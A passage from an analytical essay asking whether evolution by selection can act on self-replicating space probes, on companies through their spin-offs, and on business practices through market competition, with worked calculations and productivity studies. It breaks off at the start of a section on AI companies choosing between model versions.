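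### Twenty-three generations or twenty thousand

Ellery also argues that instructions need to survive only 23 generations of copying in a line of descent. He does not show how he gets this number, but a formula from his other papers gives a number close to it. Each probe builds two others per round, as his lunar machines do, so the population triples. After 23 rounds, one probe has become 3²³, or about 94 billion, which is roughly one for each star in the Galaxy.

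In 2022 Ellery gave figures of 24 generations and 424 billion probes. He reached that total by adding up the populations after every round, which counts surviving probes more than once. The actual population after 24 rounds would be 282 billion. The correction hardly matters, since one round more or less changes the population threefold. Most probes would also be fewer than 24 copyings removed from the first probe, with an average of 16, because older probes keep building.

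A more serious problem is that the formula ignores distance. Ellery assumes that early flights take about 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, so each covers about 10 light years. After 24 such flights, the furthest probe is 240 light years from home. At the density of stars he gives, there are only about 230,000 stars within that distance, far too few for tens of billions of probes to each visit a new one.

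*The prospect of von neumann probes* (2022), an editorial on the Sagan–Tipler debate, repeats the figure of 24 generations and puts neighbouring stars about 5 light years apart on average. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so probes that went from each star to a neighbouring one would need about 20,000 generations to cross it. To cross it in 24, they would have to fly an average of 4,200 light years at a time, which takes 42,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light.

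Builders could choose either plan, or they could send a few probes far ahead and let those probes' descendants fill in the gaps. Error-correcting codes can work with both plans. With seven stored copies, the chance of even one wrong bit after 20,000 successive replications is less than one in a billion.

Construction errors, however, can limit the number of generations. With Kowald's 5% loss per generation, a probe still has 29% of its function after 24 generations, well above the 10% at which replication stops. To survive 20,000 generations, it could lose no more than about 0.0115% each time. More generations would also give selection more time to act on heritable construction errors. A fault that gave a 1% advantage would increase its ratio to the normal type by only 27% in 24 generations, but could take over in 20,000 if it remained advantageous and heritable.

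The number of generations also matters to an argument by the scientists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand, who suggested in 2005 that some mutant probes would prey on others and stop the expansion. Ellery considers such predators unlikely, partly because so few generations are needed, but few are needed only if the probes make long flights. Wiley replies that predators could catch other probes only at stars, since chasing them through interstellar space would be hopeless. The predators would also have to stop to replicate, so they could not easily overtake the expanding front.

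*Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) simulated predator and prey probes on a network of stars and found that large numbers of prey survived. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) likewise concludes that mutated probes cannot explain why we see no probes. Both studies assume that working predators already exist, so they do not indicate how likely a copying error is to produce one.

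### Six safeguards for machines on the Moon

Codes are one of six safeguards that Ellery and Eiben propose in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* for machines that would build industry on the Moon.

- A central factory builds all the machines, so none of them can replicate by itself.
- People on Earth can withhold salt. The machines need its sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, to make such things as motor magnets and silicone oil.
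- A depot at the Moon's south pole can withhold tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which the machines need for tool steel, magnets and light sensors.
- The machines' neural networks have fixed settings and cannot learn after manufacture.
- The machines can receive messages but cannot send them to each other, so they cannot pool their computing power.
- Error-correcting codes and several stored copies protect the instructions.

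Ellery and Eiben reject the first as impractical because it gives up most of the benefits of self-replication. The next two are kill switches that depend on the Moon's particular shortages and on someone who can cut off supplies. A probe at another star would mine its own materials, and Ellery accepts that codes would work there but the kill switches would not.

Fixed neural networks create what Ellery and Eiben call a quandary. Imperfect manufacture makes the circuits vary slightly from one machine to the next, so somebody or something has to adjust them. A probe that could make these adjustments itself would have some of the ability to learn that the safeguard is meant to remove. Wiley would instead rely on the probe's intelligence. He expects an advanced probe to be more intelligent than a human and able to recognise a dangerously abnormal offspring. This could catch faults that no code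 detects, but safety would then depend on the parent's judgement, which may also be faulty.

Ellery and Eiben are also less certain than Ellery is in later papers. They allow that codes may have slowed evolution rather than halted it, since errors will eventually appear if the population grows beyond its limit. In the table above, how soon errors appear depends mostly on how many copies of each bit the machines store.

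### Worn tools and impure metal

In July 2026, the metallurgist Peter Marinko started a discussion on the interstellar travel blog Centauri Dreams about the problems that codes do not solve. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) notes that people on Earth concentrate ore using gravity, water and air, but an asteroid has none of these in useful amounts. Smelting requires furnaces with heat-resistant linings, which must themselves be made in a furnace. The probe must also survive the flight, and engineers have no experience of machines lasting much longer than Voyager's fifty years.

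To get around some of these obstacles, readers suggested spinning the factory to create artificial gravity and using magnetic fields to hold molten metal without a container. In *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) concedes that magnetic fields would work for melting nickel-iron, but not for extracting metal from oxides, which needs a hot, closed furnace. He adds that impurities a thousandth of a millimetre across can start cracks that ruin a steel bearing.

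Another reader, Randy Chung, proposed that a probe start with crude tools and use them to make better ones, as people did. This means that q in Kowald's model does not have to be below 1. Machinists can make accurately flat plates by grinding three rough ones against each other in turn, without a flat original. A probe could also check its rulers against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star. Errors of size and shape therefore need not build up from one generation to the next. Measurement only lets the probe reject bad parts, which takes time and material, and does not purify the metal.

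Impure metal is also a poor basis for evolution. A probe that finds bad ore may build defective copies, but those copies will build their offspring with ore from another star system. The defect persists only if the defective probes build defective tools, and even then it is likely to slow replication, so selection would mostly remove such lines.

Several readers pointed to life as proof that self-replication from raw materials is possible. Marinko answers that life achieves this by tolerating many errors, losing most of its offspring and taking billions of years. Engineers could design a probe that works the same way, but they would then have "seeded a biosphere" and could no longer predict what it would become. Tolerance of errors also helped the programs in Tierra and Avida to evolve. A probe can cope with bad materials by accepting imprecise parts without becoming unpredictable in this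 way, as long as its instructions remain exact rather than varying to suit the materials.

Marinko doubts that a probe could make everything it needs. The 1980 NASA study of a lunar factory assumed that the factory could make 90–96% of its own parts, and he expects the rest to include the parts that are hardest to make, such as computer chips and precision bearings. A reader, Alex Tolley, suggested a factory ship that carries a stock of these parts from star to star. Marinko replies that the stock divided by the amount needed per copy gives the number of generations before replication stops. This is right if the factory ship builds one probe at each stop. But if the probes replicate and share the stock among their offspring, the same division gives the total number of copies, so enough parts for 100 copies would run out in the fifth round of tripling.

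## Companies and their spin-offs

Unlike self-copying nanodevices and space probes, companies already exist, and researchers have decades of records on how long they last and where their founders came from. When people leave a company to start another in the same industry, economists call the new company a spin-off. One can treat it as the old company's offspring and ask what it inherits.

### Yudkowsky's argument about companies

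In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky accepts that companies compete for limited resources, sometimes die and occasionally spin off children. Metzger's argument requires little more than that. But Yudkowsky doubts that the children are similar enough to their parents. He argues that much of a company's character comes from its key officers, and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission", so if the chief executive stays with the parent company, the spin-off has to find another one.

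Whatever a spin-off inherits fades with each further generation, which is why he sets a limit of four generations. Companies have also gone through few generations so far. Even if they copied themselves as exactly as DNA does, he writes, they would be at most ten generations into the "RNA World", a hypothetical early stage of life in which RNA molecules copied themselves.

Incompetent companies go bankrupt more often, so the survivors are better than average. Yudkowsky regards this as a single round of sorting, like the sorting of stars. In his view, people supply the complicated features. A founder or manager designs a change that would take a thousand bits to describe, and the later risk of bankruptcy contributes only "a handful of additional bits".

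He gives no figure for the resemblance between parent and spin-off, although his limit of four generations depends on it. If the correlation between parent and spin-off in some feature is 0.5, and companies resemble their grandparents only through their parents, the correlation with the original company falls to 0.25 after two generations and about 0.06, which is close to zero, after four. If the correlation between parent and spin-off were 0.9, the correlation with the original company would still be 0.66 after four generations and would take about 26 generations to fall to 0.06.

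If the spread of the feature stays constant, the correlation between parent and spin-off equals the inherited fraction h in the earlier formula for accumulated selection. With a correlation of 0.5, the accumulated gain therefore never exceeds one generation's shift.

### How many bits bankruptcy can supply

A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The most that a round of failures can contribute is

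bits of selection = log₂(1 / share of companies that survive).

The table compares this with a feature that takes 300 bits to specify. The last column assumes that companies pass on the results of each round perfectly.

| Share of companies removed | Bits per round, at most | Rounds needed for 300 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | About 2,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 300 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 90 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 30 |

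Luck makes the real contribution much smaller. Suppose half of all companies have a useful feature, and 40% of those with it fail, compared with 60% of those without it. Half of the companies disappear, but the share with the feature rises only from 50% to 60%. That is about 0.03 bits of selection for the feature, rather than one bit.

Complicated features need far more than this. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so a page of office procedures with 2,000 letters holds about 2,000 bits. Even if nine-tenths of that detail made no difference to the company, selection would need 60 rounds in which 90% of companies failed to produce the remaining 200 bits. It is much more likely that somebody wrote the page than that selection produced it.

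The calculation covers only the failure of whole companies. Practices also change without a bankruptcy, because managers drop those that don't work and copy others from unrelated firms.

### How long companies last

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) estimated the lifespans of more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped. About half the companies disappeared within a decade. The estimates ranged from 7 to 12 years, but the lowest one left out companies that were still reporting sales when the study period ended.

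Most of these companies did not fail, so their half-life of ten years does not mean that selection supplied one bit per decade. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the deaths, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. If only bankruptcy and liquidation count as failure, then failure removed about 4% of companies per decade and supplied at most 0.06 bits of selection. Counting all the deaths listed as "other" or "unlisted" as failures too raises the maximum to about 0.4 bits.

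Daepp and colleagues point out that an acquired company often survives in some form inside its buyer. The buyer may have wanted it because it was good or because it was cheap, so acquisitions don't clearly favour competence.

Lifespans also give a rough test of whether some companies are persistently better at surviving than others. If they are, the weak ones should disappear early, and the death rate should fall with age. Daepp and colleagues found that the rate is roughly the same at all ages. Either the lasting differences are small, or something such as growing rigidity offsets them by making older companies more likely to die.

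Death rates must vary somewhat, however. At a constant death rate of 10% a year, only about one company in 500 million would last two centuries, yet several in Japan and Europe have lasted that long. The Japanese company Kongo Gumi, reputedly the world's oldest, dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

Publicly traded companies have already survived their riskiest years, so selection may be stronger among small firms. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, followed 513 law firms in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. He counted a firm as failed if it disappeared from the legal directory or shrank to a single lawyer. By that measure 333 firms failed, about 8% a year. At that rate more than half of firms fail within a decade. That supplies at most 1.2 bits in ten years, or about six over the fifty years.

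### How many generations have passed

*Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) compares studies of spin-offs in several industries. In cars, lasers, semiconductors and law, companies became more likely to produce a spin-off until they were about 14 years old, an age that most never reached. If a generation is 14 years, Yudkowsky's ten generations take 140 years, which is reasonable for modern companies. The 768 generations in the earlier example of a 3% advantage would take almost 11,000 years.

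In some industries, new generations of companies appear faster. In 1957, eight employees left another firm and founded Fairchild Semiconductor, which produced 24 spin-offs. One was Intel, which had six spin-offs of its own. Counting the firm that Fairchild's founders left, that makes four generations in about thirty years.

But most new companies have no parent in their own industry. Only 137 of Phillips's 513 law firms, or 27%, had a founder who had worked at another Silicon Valley law firm in the previous three years. If that share applied in every generation, only about one firm in 200 would have an unbroken line of four ancestors.

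Real lines of descent are longer than that, because some of the other founders had worked for law firms elsewhere. But founders who start from scratch inherit nothing from earlier selection among law firms. This strengthens the argument in Yudkowsky's essay, which does not mention it. If 27% of new firms inherit half of their parents' difference from the baseline and the rest inherit none, h for the whole population is only 0.135.

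### What spin-offs inherit

The most direct measurements are of companies that made computer disk drives. *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) covers the industry from 1977 to 1997, when 40 spin-offs entered it. The researchers scored each company's technology by how densely its drives stored data, compared with the best drive of the same diameter on the market. They also scored how often each company was among the first to sell drives of a new diameter.

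Spin-offs weakly resembled their parents in both technology and pioneering. After adjusting for factors such as age and sales, a parent's lead of 0.10 on the technology score was associated with a lead of 0.015 for its spin-off. For pioneering, the figure was 0.011. If we take these slopes as the inherited fraction h, then h is 0.15 for technology and 0.11 for pioneering, well below the 0.5 assumed above.

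A simpler comparison gives a higher inherited fraction, 0.26. Of the spin-offs whose parents had pioneered a new diameter, 33% became pioneers, compared with 6.8% of other spin-offs. For a yes-or-no feature, the inherited fraction is the difference between these two shares. At this rate, less than half a percent of the original difference would remain after four generations.

Only four of the 40 spin-offs started with a lower technology score than their parents. In Price's equation, this improvement belongs to the transmission term, not the selection term. The scoring exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because companies that made drives in many diameters tended to score lower. Still, the improvement fits Yudkowsky's view that people, rather than selection among companies, produce most improvements.

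Klepper and Sleeper (2005), in *Entry by Spinoffs*, examined every company that entered the laser industry up to 1994. They too concluded that spin-offs inherit knowledge from their parent companies, and that this knowledge shapes what spin-offs are like when they are founded.

Founders of spin-offs often leave to do something their employer refuses to do. Klepper and Thompson traced eight of nine leading spin-offs in the early American car industry to disagreements. The controlling owners of Olds Motor Works forced out Ransom Olds in 1904 after he clashed with them over whether to build larger cars, and he founded Reo. Two years later, the head of sales and the chief engineer left after the owners withdrew support for their four-cylinder car. These are famous cases, and the evidence includes the founders' own accounts, which may flatter them.

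Similarly, Seagate and Miniscribe had developed a 3.5-inch disk drive but decided not to sell it, so some of their disaffected employees founded Conner Peripherals. Such a spin-off inherits most of its technical knowledge from its parent but differs on the point that made the founders leave. The founders choose this change, whereas a mutation in DNA is random, and the change is the reason the company reproduces at all.

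A commenter on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* objected that companies pass on much more than a vague personality. They hand over documents, computer programs, business methods and employees, and much of this is digital. The commenter argued that companies evolve in the ordinary biological sense because the frequencies of these things change over time.

By that definition they do, and a founder can copy a program exactly. But the program is passed on only as long as each new company chooses to keep it, and a programmer created its complexity. The objection shows that Yudkowsky's title is too sweeping, but it doesn't explain how selection among companies could build complex features.

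### Which companies have offspring

Selection favours whatever makes companies produce more spin-offs, even if it doesn't make them more profitable. Klepper and Thompson report that better companies produced more spin-offs in cars, tyres, semiconductors, disk drives and lasers. But spin-offs also became more common around the time of a takeover or after an outsider became chief executive. These upheavals are events in a company's history, so its spin-offs are unlikely to inherit them.

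*Is success hereditary?* (Dick, Hussinger and colleagues, 2011), a much broader study, found instead that less profitable firms produced slightly more new ventures than more profitable firms of the same size. It used linked Dutch records of employers and newly self-employed people in manufacturing and services, in which 19,895 firms produced 26,010 new ventures between 1999 and 2004. A firm with a return on assets ten percentage points higher produced only about 0.003 fewer ventures per year.

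The two results concern different kinds of offspring. Klepper and Thompson mainly studied young, innovative industries and spin-offs that stayed in them. Most of the Dutch ventures were one-person businesses, and their founders did not have to stay in the same industry. For companies in general, the covariance between profitability and number of offspring therefore seems to be close to zero.

Spin-offs can also endanger the parent company. In Phillips's data, a law firm's failure rate rose about fourfold when one of its lawyers left to found another firm, then declined over the following years. The increase was larger when the new firm worked in many of the same areas of law. Phillips controlled for ordinary departures, so the loss of staff alone does not explain the increase.

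Selection through spin-offs would therefore favour companies that train capable people and then quarrel with them. Fairchild fits this description. Internal turmoil drove out many employees who went on to found other companies, and it eventually led to Fairchild's own decline.

### Inherited ability or a well-chosen moment to leave

To some extent, more successful companies have more successful spin-offs, which somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's argument. Klepper and Thompson found this pattern in cars, tyres, semiconductors, disk drives and law, though not in lasers. In the Dutch study, among the 438 ventures with usable financial records, those whose founders came from profitable firms also tended to be more profitable.

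Phillips found that during their first six years, spin-off law firms failed at a rate 38% lower than new firms whose founders had no recent local experience. Spin-offs whose parent had recently failed were about twice as likely to fail in a given year as other spin-offs. Both effects are much larger than a 3% advantage.

However, founders choose when to leave, and this can make success look inherited when it is not. Suppose employees of a successful firm and a struggling firm have equally good business ideas, with values spread evenly from 0 to 100. Employees of the successful firm have good jobs and leave only for ideas above 80, while those at the struggling firm leave for anything above 40. The struggling firm then produces three times as many ventures, but their average value is 70, compared with 90 for the successful firm's.

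This would explain both Dutch results without inheritance. Dick and colleagues mention this explanation too, but they prefer another, that successful firms teach their employees more. Successful firms may also hire more capable people.

Cumulative selection requires traits that can be passed on through several generations. A spin-off's employees can learn from its founder how to run a company, and they may take that knowledge to a third company. The founder's talent or good timing affects only one generation because employees can't inherit it.

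In the disk drive industry, established companies also set up or backed new ventures of their own. According to Agarwal and colleagues, these ventures had almost the same technological lead over other newcomers as spin-offs did, but only the spin-offs survived longer than other newcomers. Inherited technology alone therefore does not seem to explain the spin-offs' longer survival. The researchers suggest that the employees who leave have more entrepreneurial ability, and that parent companies burden the ventures they control. The comparison is imprecise because there were few company-backed ventures.

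The law firms provide better evidence of real inheritance. Firms founded by former name partners, the senior lawyers whose names their old firms carried, resembled those old firms more closely than firms founded by junior lawyers did. They were also less likely to fail on average. But name partners from large firms did not have this advantage and did worse than junior lawyers from large firms, which suggests that the advantage doesn't come simply from name partners being better lawyers.

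Phillips argues that name partners who left large firms to found small ones brought habits suited to a large organisation, which harmed the new firms. The founders' choice of when to leave is a poor explanation for the new firms' difficulties, because a name partner gives up a great deal by leaving a large firm and should do so only for an excellent opportunity. Phillips also thought it unlikely that the large firms had pushed out their weaker name partners, since firms usually avoid the publicity and tend to fail more often after such a departure.

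Companies can therefore inherit harmful habits as well as useful ones, and selection can act on both. The effects may be large in one generation, but they accumulate very little. Even if inheritance explained all the resemblance in pioneering between disk-drive makers and their spin-offs, h = 0.26 would limit the accumulated gain to about 35% of the effect of selection in a single generation.

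## Market competition and the copying of business practices

Spin-offs inherit too little from their parent companies for selection among companies to produce anything complicated. But a business practice can spread without anyone founding a company, for example when a manager copies a competitor's way of scheduling repairs. Some economists therefore treat the practice as the replicator and the company as the interactor, the whole that the market acts on. If they are right, it matters much less that a company cannot give a spin-off a copy of its chief executive.

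### Routines and business plans

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed this idea in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They used the word "routine" for any regular way a firm does things, from running a machine to deciding how much to spend on research. Routines play the role of genes in their theory because they persist and largely determine what a firm does next. In their models, a firm keeps its routines if its profits are satisfactory, and otherwise tries to invent better ones or copy them from other firms. Profitable firms also expand, so their routines govern a larger share of the industry.

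New routines, unlike mutations, tend to appear when firms need them, and firms pass on what they have learned. Nelson and Winter called their theory "unabashedly Lamarckian", after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on features they acquire during their lives.

Eric Beinhocker's *The Origin of Wealth* (2006) uses a larger unit, the business plan, which includes everything a business does to make and sell its products. A reader of *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* argued that such plans meet all of Yudkowsky's conditions for complex adaptation. Another reader doubted that people copy them accurately, since people can understand the same concept quite differently.

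Loose copying would limit how much change selection can accumulate, as it does for spin-offs. Firms can copy software and documents exactly, but an exact copy of a manual does not guarantee the same practice, because much depends on unwritten skills. Nelson and Winter expected that a firm could repeat its own routine in a new plant, where experienced staff can demonstrate it, more easily than it could imitate a competitor's.

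People also change practices on purpose while copying them, which the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson call guided variation. In Price's equation, it belongs to the transmission term. Guided variation can improve practices quickly even if no firm grows at another's expense, so improvement alone is not evidence of selection.

### Does competition make firms maximise profit?

Economists were arguing about selection among firms long before Nelson and Winter's book. Critics of the textbook assumption that firms maximize profit objected that real managers do not make the necessary calculations. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian replied that the assumption was unnecessary, because firms that make profits survive regardless of why they act as they do.

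Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be driving later. This is one-step selection, like the sorting of stars. But Alchian also included a form of inheritance, naming imitation, innovation and profit as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

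Alchian claimed only that surviving firms make some profit, not that they maximise it. Milton Friedman went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), arguing that firms prosper and expand if they behave much as a profit-maximiser would, and lose resources if they do not. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit, even if their managers act out of habit or by chance.

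Edith Penrose had already criticised Alchian in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). She objected that firms have nothing like genetic inheritance, and that people can deliberately change both their firm and the market around it. She also argued that animals compete because they produce more offspring than their surroundings can support, whereas firms face competition because other people want profits and set up or expand firms to get them. Alchian's argument therefore relies on the profit motive, which he had hoped to leave out.

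Winter examined Friedman's mechanism in a 1964 essay, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*. High profits can favour a way of doing business only if the firm keeps doing business that way, so the argument depends on something like heredity. It also requires profitable firms to expand, but their owners may prefer to spend the profits on other things. And selection acts only on the methods that firms already use, so even the best of them may earn far less than the maximum possible profit.

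Fontanelli (2025), in *Theories of market selection*, finds that rival schools still disagree about how selection works, though they increasingly try to reproduce the same facts about differences between firms. But economists can answer Winter's question about expansion with data.

### Price's equation for an industry

Economists usually look for selection in productivity, the amount a firm produces from given inputs. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked, while multifactor productivity also accounts for capital and materials. An industry's productivity is the average of its firms' productivity, weighted by market share.

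Let q be a firm's market share at the start of a period, z its productivity, and Z the industry average. If the same firms exist throughout, then

change in average productivity = Σ q Δz + Σ Δq (z − Z) + Σ Δq Δz.

The first term is the improvement within firms. The second, the between-firm term, is positive when market share moves towards firms that were already more productive. It is the selection term in Price's equation, with market share in place of number of offspring. The third, the cross term, is positive when firms gain share while becoming more productive. The first and third terms make up Price's transmission term.

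Suppose firm A has a productivity of 100, firm B has 80, and each has half the market. A then improves to 120 and its share rises to 60%, while B stays at 80. The industry average rises from 90 to 104. In the formula above, 10 of the 14 points come from improvement within A, 2 from the between-firm term and 2 from the cross term.

Another common method uses the average of each firm's starting and final values, which divides the cross term equally between the other two.

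| Method | Within firms | Between firms | Cross term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Average values | 11 | 3 | None | 14 |

Selection therefore accounts for 14% of the change by the first method and 21% by the second. If A won its extra customers because of its improvement, one could also count the whole cross term as selection, which gives 29%.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, add terms for entry and exit. A new business raises the industry's average productivity if it is more productive than the industry was at the start, and a closure raises it if the closed business was less productive. For example, if a firm with a tenth of the market and a productivity of 60 closes in an industry that averages 90, its exit contributes 3 points.

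### How strong market selection is

Foster and colleagues applied both methods to American factories from 1977 to 1987, when multifactor productivity in the average industry rose by about 10%.

| Share of productivity growth | Within plants | Between plants | Cross term | Entry and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| Average values | 65% | 10% | None | 25% |

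The two methods give the same result only for entry and exit, which supplied a quarter of the growth. The contribution of shifts between existing plants could be slightly negative or fairly large, depending on how one treats the cross term.

Entry and exit can matter much more in other industries. *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, by the same three economists, attributes virtually all the growth of labour productivity in American retailing to new stores replacing less productive ones. But much of this replacement happened within chains, which closed some stores and opened others. Managers who choose which stores to close and which format to copy are practising breeder selection, so a shift between establishments does not always result from market competition.

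Selection among existing firms looks weak in Europe. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) covers about 36,000 manufacturing firms in four countries between 2000 and 2007. Its analysis uses average values and leaves out entry and exit. In the median industry, shifts between firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 6% in the United Kingdom, 9% in the United States and −1% in Germany. The rest came from changes within firms.

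Firms varied widely in productivity, which gave selection something to act on. In the United Kingdom, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. But productivity was not closely connected to growth. Differences in productivity, including recent changes, accounted for only 14–19% of the variation in sales growth in the median industry of each country.

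Nearly all of this small effect came from changes in productivity rather than from its level. In the median industry, a firm that became 10% more productive grew by about 2 percentage points more that year, but the estimates imply that this extra growth stopped the next year even if the firm kept its productivity lead. Many evolutionary models predict that a firm with above-average productivity keeps gaining market share. If a firm grew 2% faster than its competitors every year, its sales would double relative to theirs in 35 years, whereas a single year of faster growth leaves it only 2% ahead.

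If a firm's sales rise for reasons other than productivity while its staff stays the same, its output per worker rises too. Dosi and colleagues accept that this feedback would make their estimates of selection too high, which strengthens their conclusion that selection is weak.

*Corporate performances and market selection*, an earlier study by Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, tested the steps in Friedman's argument separately, using Italian data for 1991–2004 and French data for 1989–2004. More productive firms were clearly more profitable, but in most industries profitability accounted for only about 5% of the variation in growth, and productivity usually accounted for less. Despite their higher profits, efficient firms did not reliably expand, as Winter had suspected.

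In Canada, the most productive firms may not grow fastest. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025) find in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* that the growth of a firm's fixed assets first rises with its labour productivity and then falls.

Other recent work mostly finds little selection among existing firms. *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026) separates improvements in the use of capital from improvements in the use of labour in Chinese state-owned manufacturing between 1999 and 2008. Changes within surviving firms accounted for about three-quarters of the capital improvement and 61% of the labour improvement, while shifts of market share between survivors accounted for at most 2% of either. The exit of weaker firms accounted for about 11% of the labour improvement.

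*Is Productivity Advantage of Cities Really Down To Shift, Dilation, and Truncation?* (2026) examines why Spanish firms are more productive in dense areas. It concludes that the whole difference may come from the benefits of being close to other firms, rather than from tougher competition eliminating more weak firms.

Reallocation between firms can also greatly reduce productivity, because market share does not have to move towards the most efficient firms. *Worker Quality, Matching and Productivity Slowdown* (2025) reports that the average firm's productivity rose, but the association between a firm's productivity and its share of output weakened. The weaker association reduced overall productivity growth by almost one percentage point a year, enough to make it negative.

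Selection may also have weakened since 2000. *Declining job reallocation in Europe* (2025) reports that jobs move between firms less than they used to in all 19 countries studied, and that employment responds less to changes in a firm's productivity. The UK's Office for National Statistics found less movement of jobs in every industry in 2024 than in 2001. CompNet's *Firm Productivity Report* (2025) adds that European firms expand readily when their productivity improves but are reluctant to shrink when it falls, which protects the less productive ones.

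### Why the estimates differ

How market share is measured can reverse the sign of a result, as in American steelmaking. In 1980 the average steelworker worked at a plant with 7,000 employees, and by 1985 at one with 4,000. The plants that shed the most workers often made the largest gains in output per hour. A plant that produces more steel with fewer people may be doing well in the market, but these plants lost share if share is measured by workforce, as Foster and colleagues did for labour productivity. By that measure, the cross term for 1977–87 was −23% of the industry's growth.

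Errors in the data have a similar effect. If a plant overstates its output in one year, both its productivity and its market share seem to rise, which inflates the cross term. Using average values reduces this problem but mixes some selection into the within-firm term.

Studies of annual changes tend to find that entry and exit contribute little, because few businesses open or close in a single year. In studies that Foster and colleagues compare, American plants that closed within a year accounted for about 2% of employment, while those that closed within ten years accounted for 28%.

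Recessions strengthen selection, at least relative to improvement within firms. By the average-value method, changes within plants accounted for about 80% of American productivity growth in good times but only about half in downturns. *Explaining wage developments in Croatia*, covering 2002 to 2023, likewise finds that workers moving between employers softened the fall in productivity during the recession and slowed productivity growth in the recovery.

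Another problem is that firms in the same official industry may not compete with each other. Dosi and colleagues point out that a small Fiat, an Audi saloon and a Ferrari have different buyers. Selection could be strong among makers of small cars and still not show up in figures for the whole car industry. This might explain why changes in productivity predict growth better than the level of productivity does, since a firm that improves becomes more competitive in its own part of the market. Testing this would require data on separate products. Bottazzi and colleagues used narrower industry categories and still found weak selection, but even those could contain several markets.

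Samples also miss firms, especially small ones. In *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics*, Cherniwchan and Najjar (2026) show that applying these formulas to a sample as if it were the whole industry gives biased results, and that correcting the bias meaningfully changes the results for India. In *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit*, Melitz and Polanec argue that the usual methods also mismeasure entry and exit. No single percentage therefore measures the strength of market selection, although shifts among surviving firms are rarely the main source of growth.

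### How well good practices spread

Even if efficient firms do not displace the others, good practices could still spread through copying. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that firms are likely to copy any successful idea. Another replied that W. Edwards Deming and others had tried to introduce statistical quality control to American manufacturers from the 1930s to the mid-1980s, but few companies had adopted it. The first reader then agreed that firms copy good ideas surprisingly rarely. Foster and colleagues also cite research finding that knowledge of new technology takes several years to reach other firms making related products.

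In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen used interviews to score 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany on 18 management practices, such as tracking performance and setting targets. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive, yet many firms had very low scores. Bad management was more common where competition was weak, and in family firms that passed control to the eldest son.

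These results do not prove that the practices caused the success, since firms that were already good may adopt more of them. For example, Foster and colleagues mention a study in which factories with advanced technology were more productive, but adopting the technology was only weakly related to later productivity gains.

A randomised experiment avoids this problem. In *Does Management Matter? Evidence from India* (2013), Bloom and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants near Mumbai. The consultants introduced practices long standard elsewhere, such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Many owners had not heard of the practices or had wrongly believed they would be unprofitable. Competition had not eliminated badly run firms either, partly because owners trusted only relatives to manage their plants. The number of men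 in an owner's family predicted the firm's size better than the quality of its management did.

When Bloom and colleagues returned about nine years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, often after a manager left. At a constant rate, that is a loss of about 7% a year. To stay equally common, a practice would have to spread from each plant that used it to another plant about once every 13 years. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few were shown to have spread to other firms. This fits Nelson and Winter's expectation that routines are easier to copy within a firm than between firms.

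### What evolves in a market

Business practices evolve in Lewontin's minimal sense. But a practice spreads mainly when managers decide to use it, so its fitness depends on whether they hear of it and believe in it. The Indian practices greatly raised productivity, but this did little to spread them to competitors. A practice promoted by a persuasive consultant could spread widely even if it had little effect on productivity.

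Intention replaces chance most completely in the creation of new business practices. Managers and engineers propose changes for a reason, but they often cannot tell in advance which ones will work. A manager who tries eight schedules and keeps the best supplies three bits of selection, perhaps within a few months. The failure of publicly traded companies supplies at most 0.4 bits per decade.

Such choices can also accumulate. Toyota's production system developed over several decades as managers and workers tried changes and kept those that helped. Nobody designed the whole system at the start, although people intended each step. Yudkowsky leaves out this selection inside firms when he compares human design with bankruptcy. His conclusion about companies still holds, because this selection does not need companies to reproduce or die.

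However, Dosi and colleagues suggest that a firm's knowledge, routines and culture change slowly and are largely beyond its managers' control in the short term. These traits therefore last long enough for selection among firms to act on them, but selection is slow because productivity is only weakly connected to growth.

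## AI companies choosing between model versions

AI companies choose between model versions much as a manager chooses between schedules. A model version is any trained state of a model that a company can test, release, alter or withdraw. Companies train candidates, test them, release one and build the next from the same data, methods or weights.

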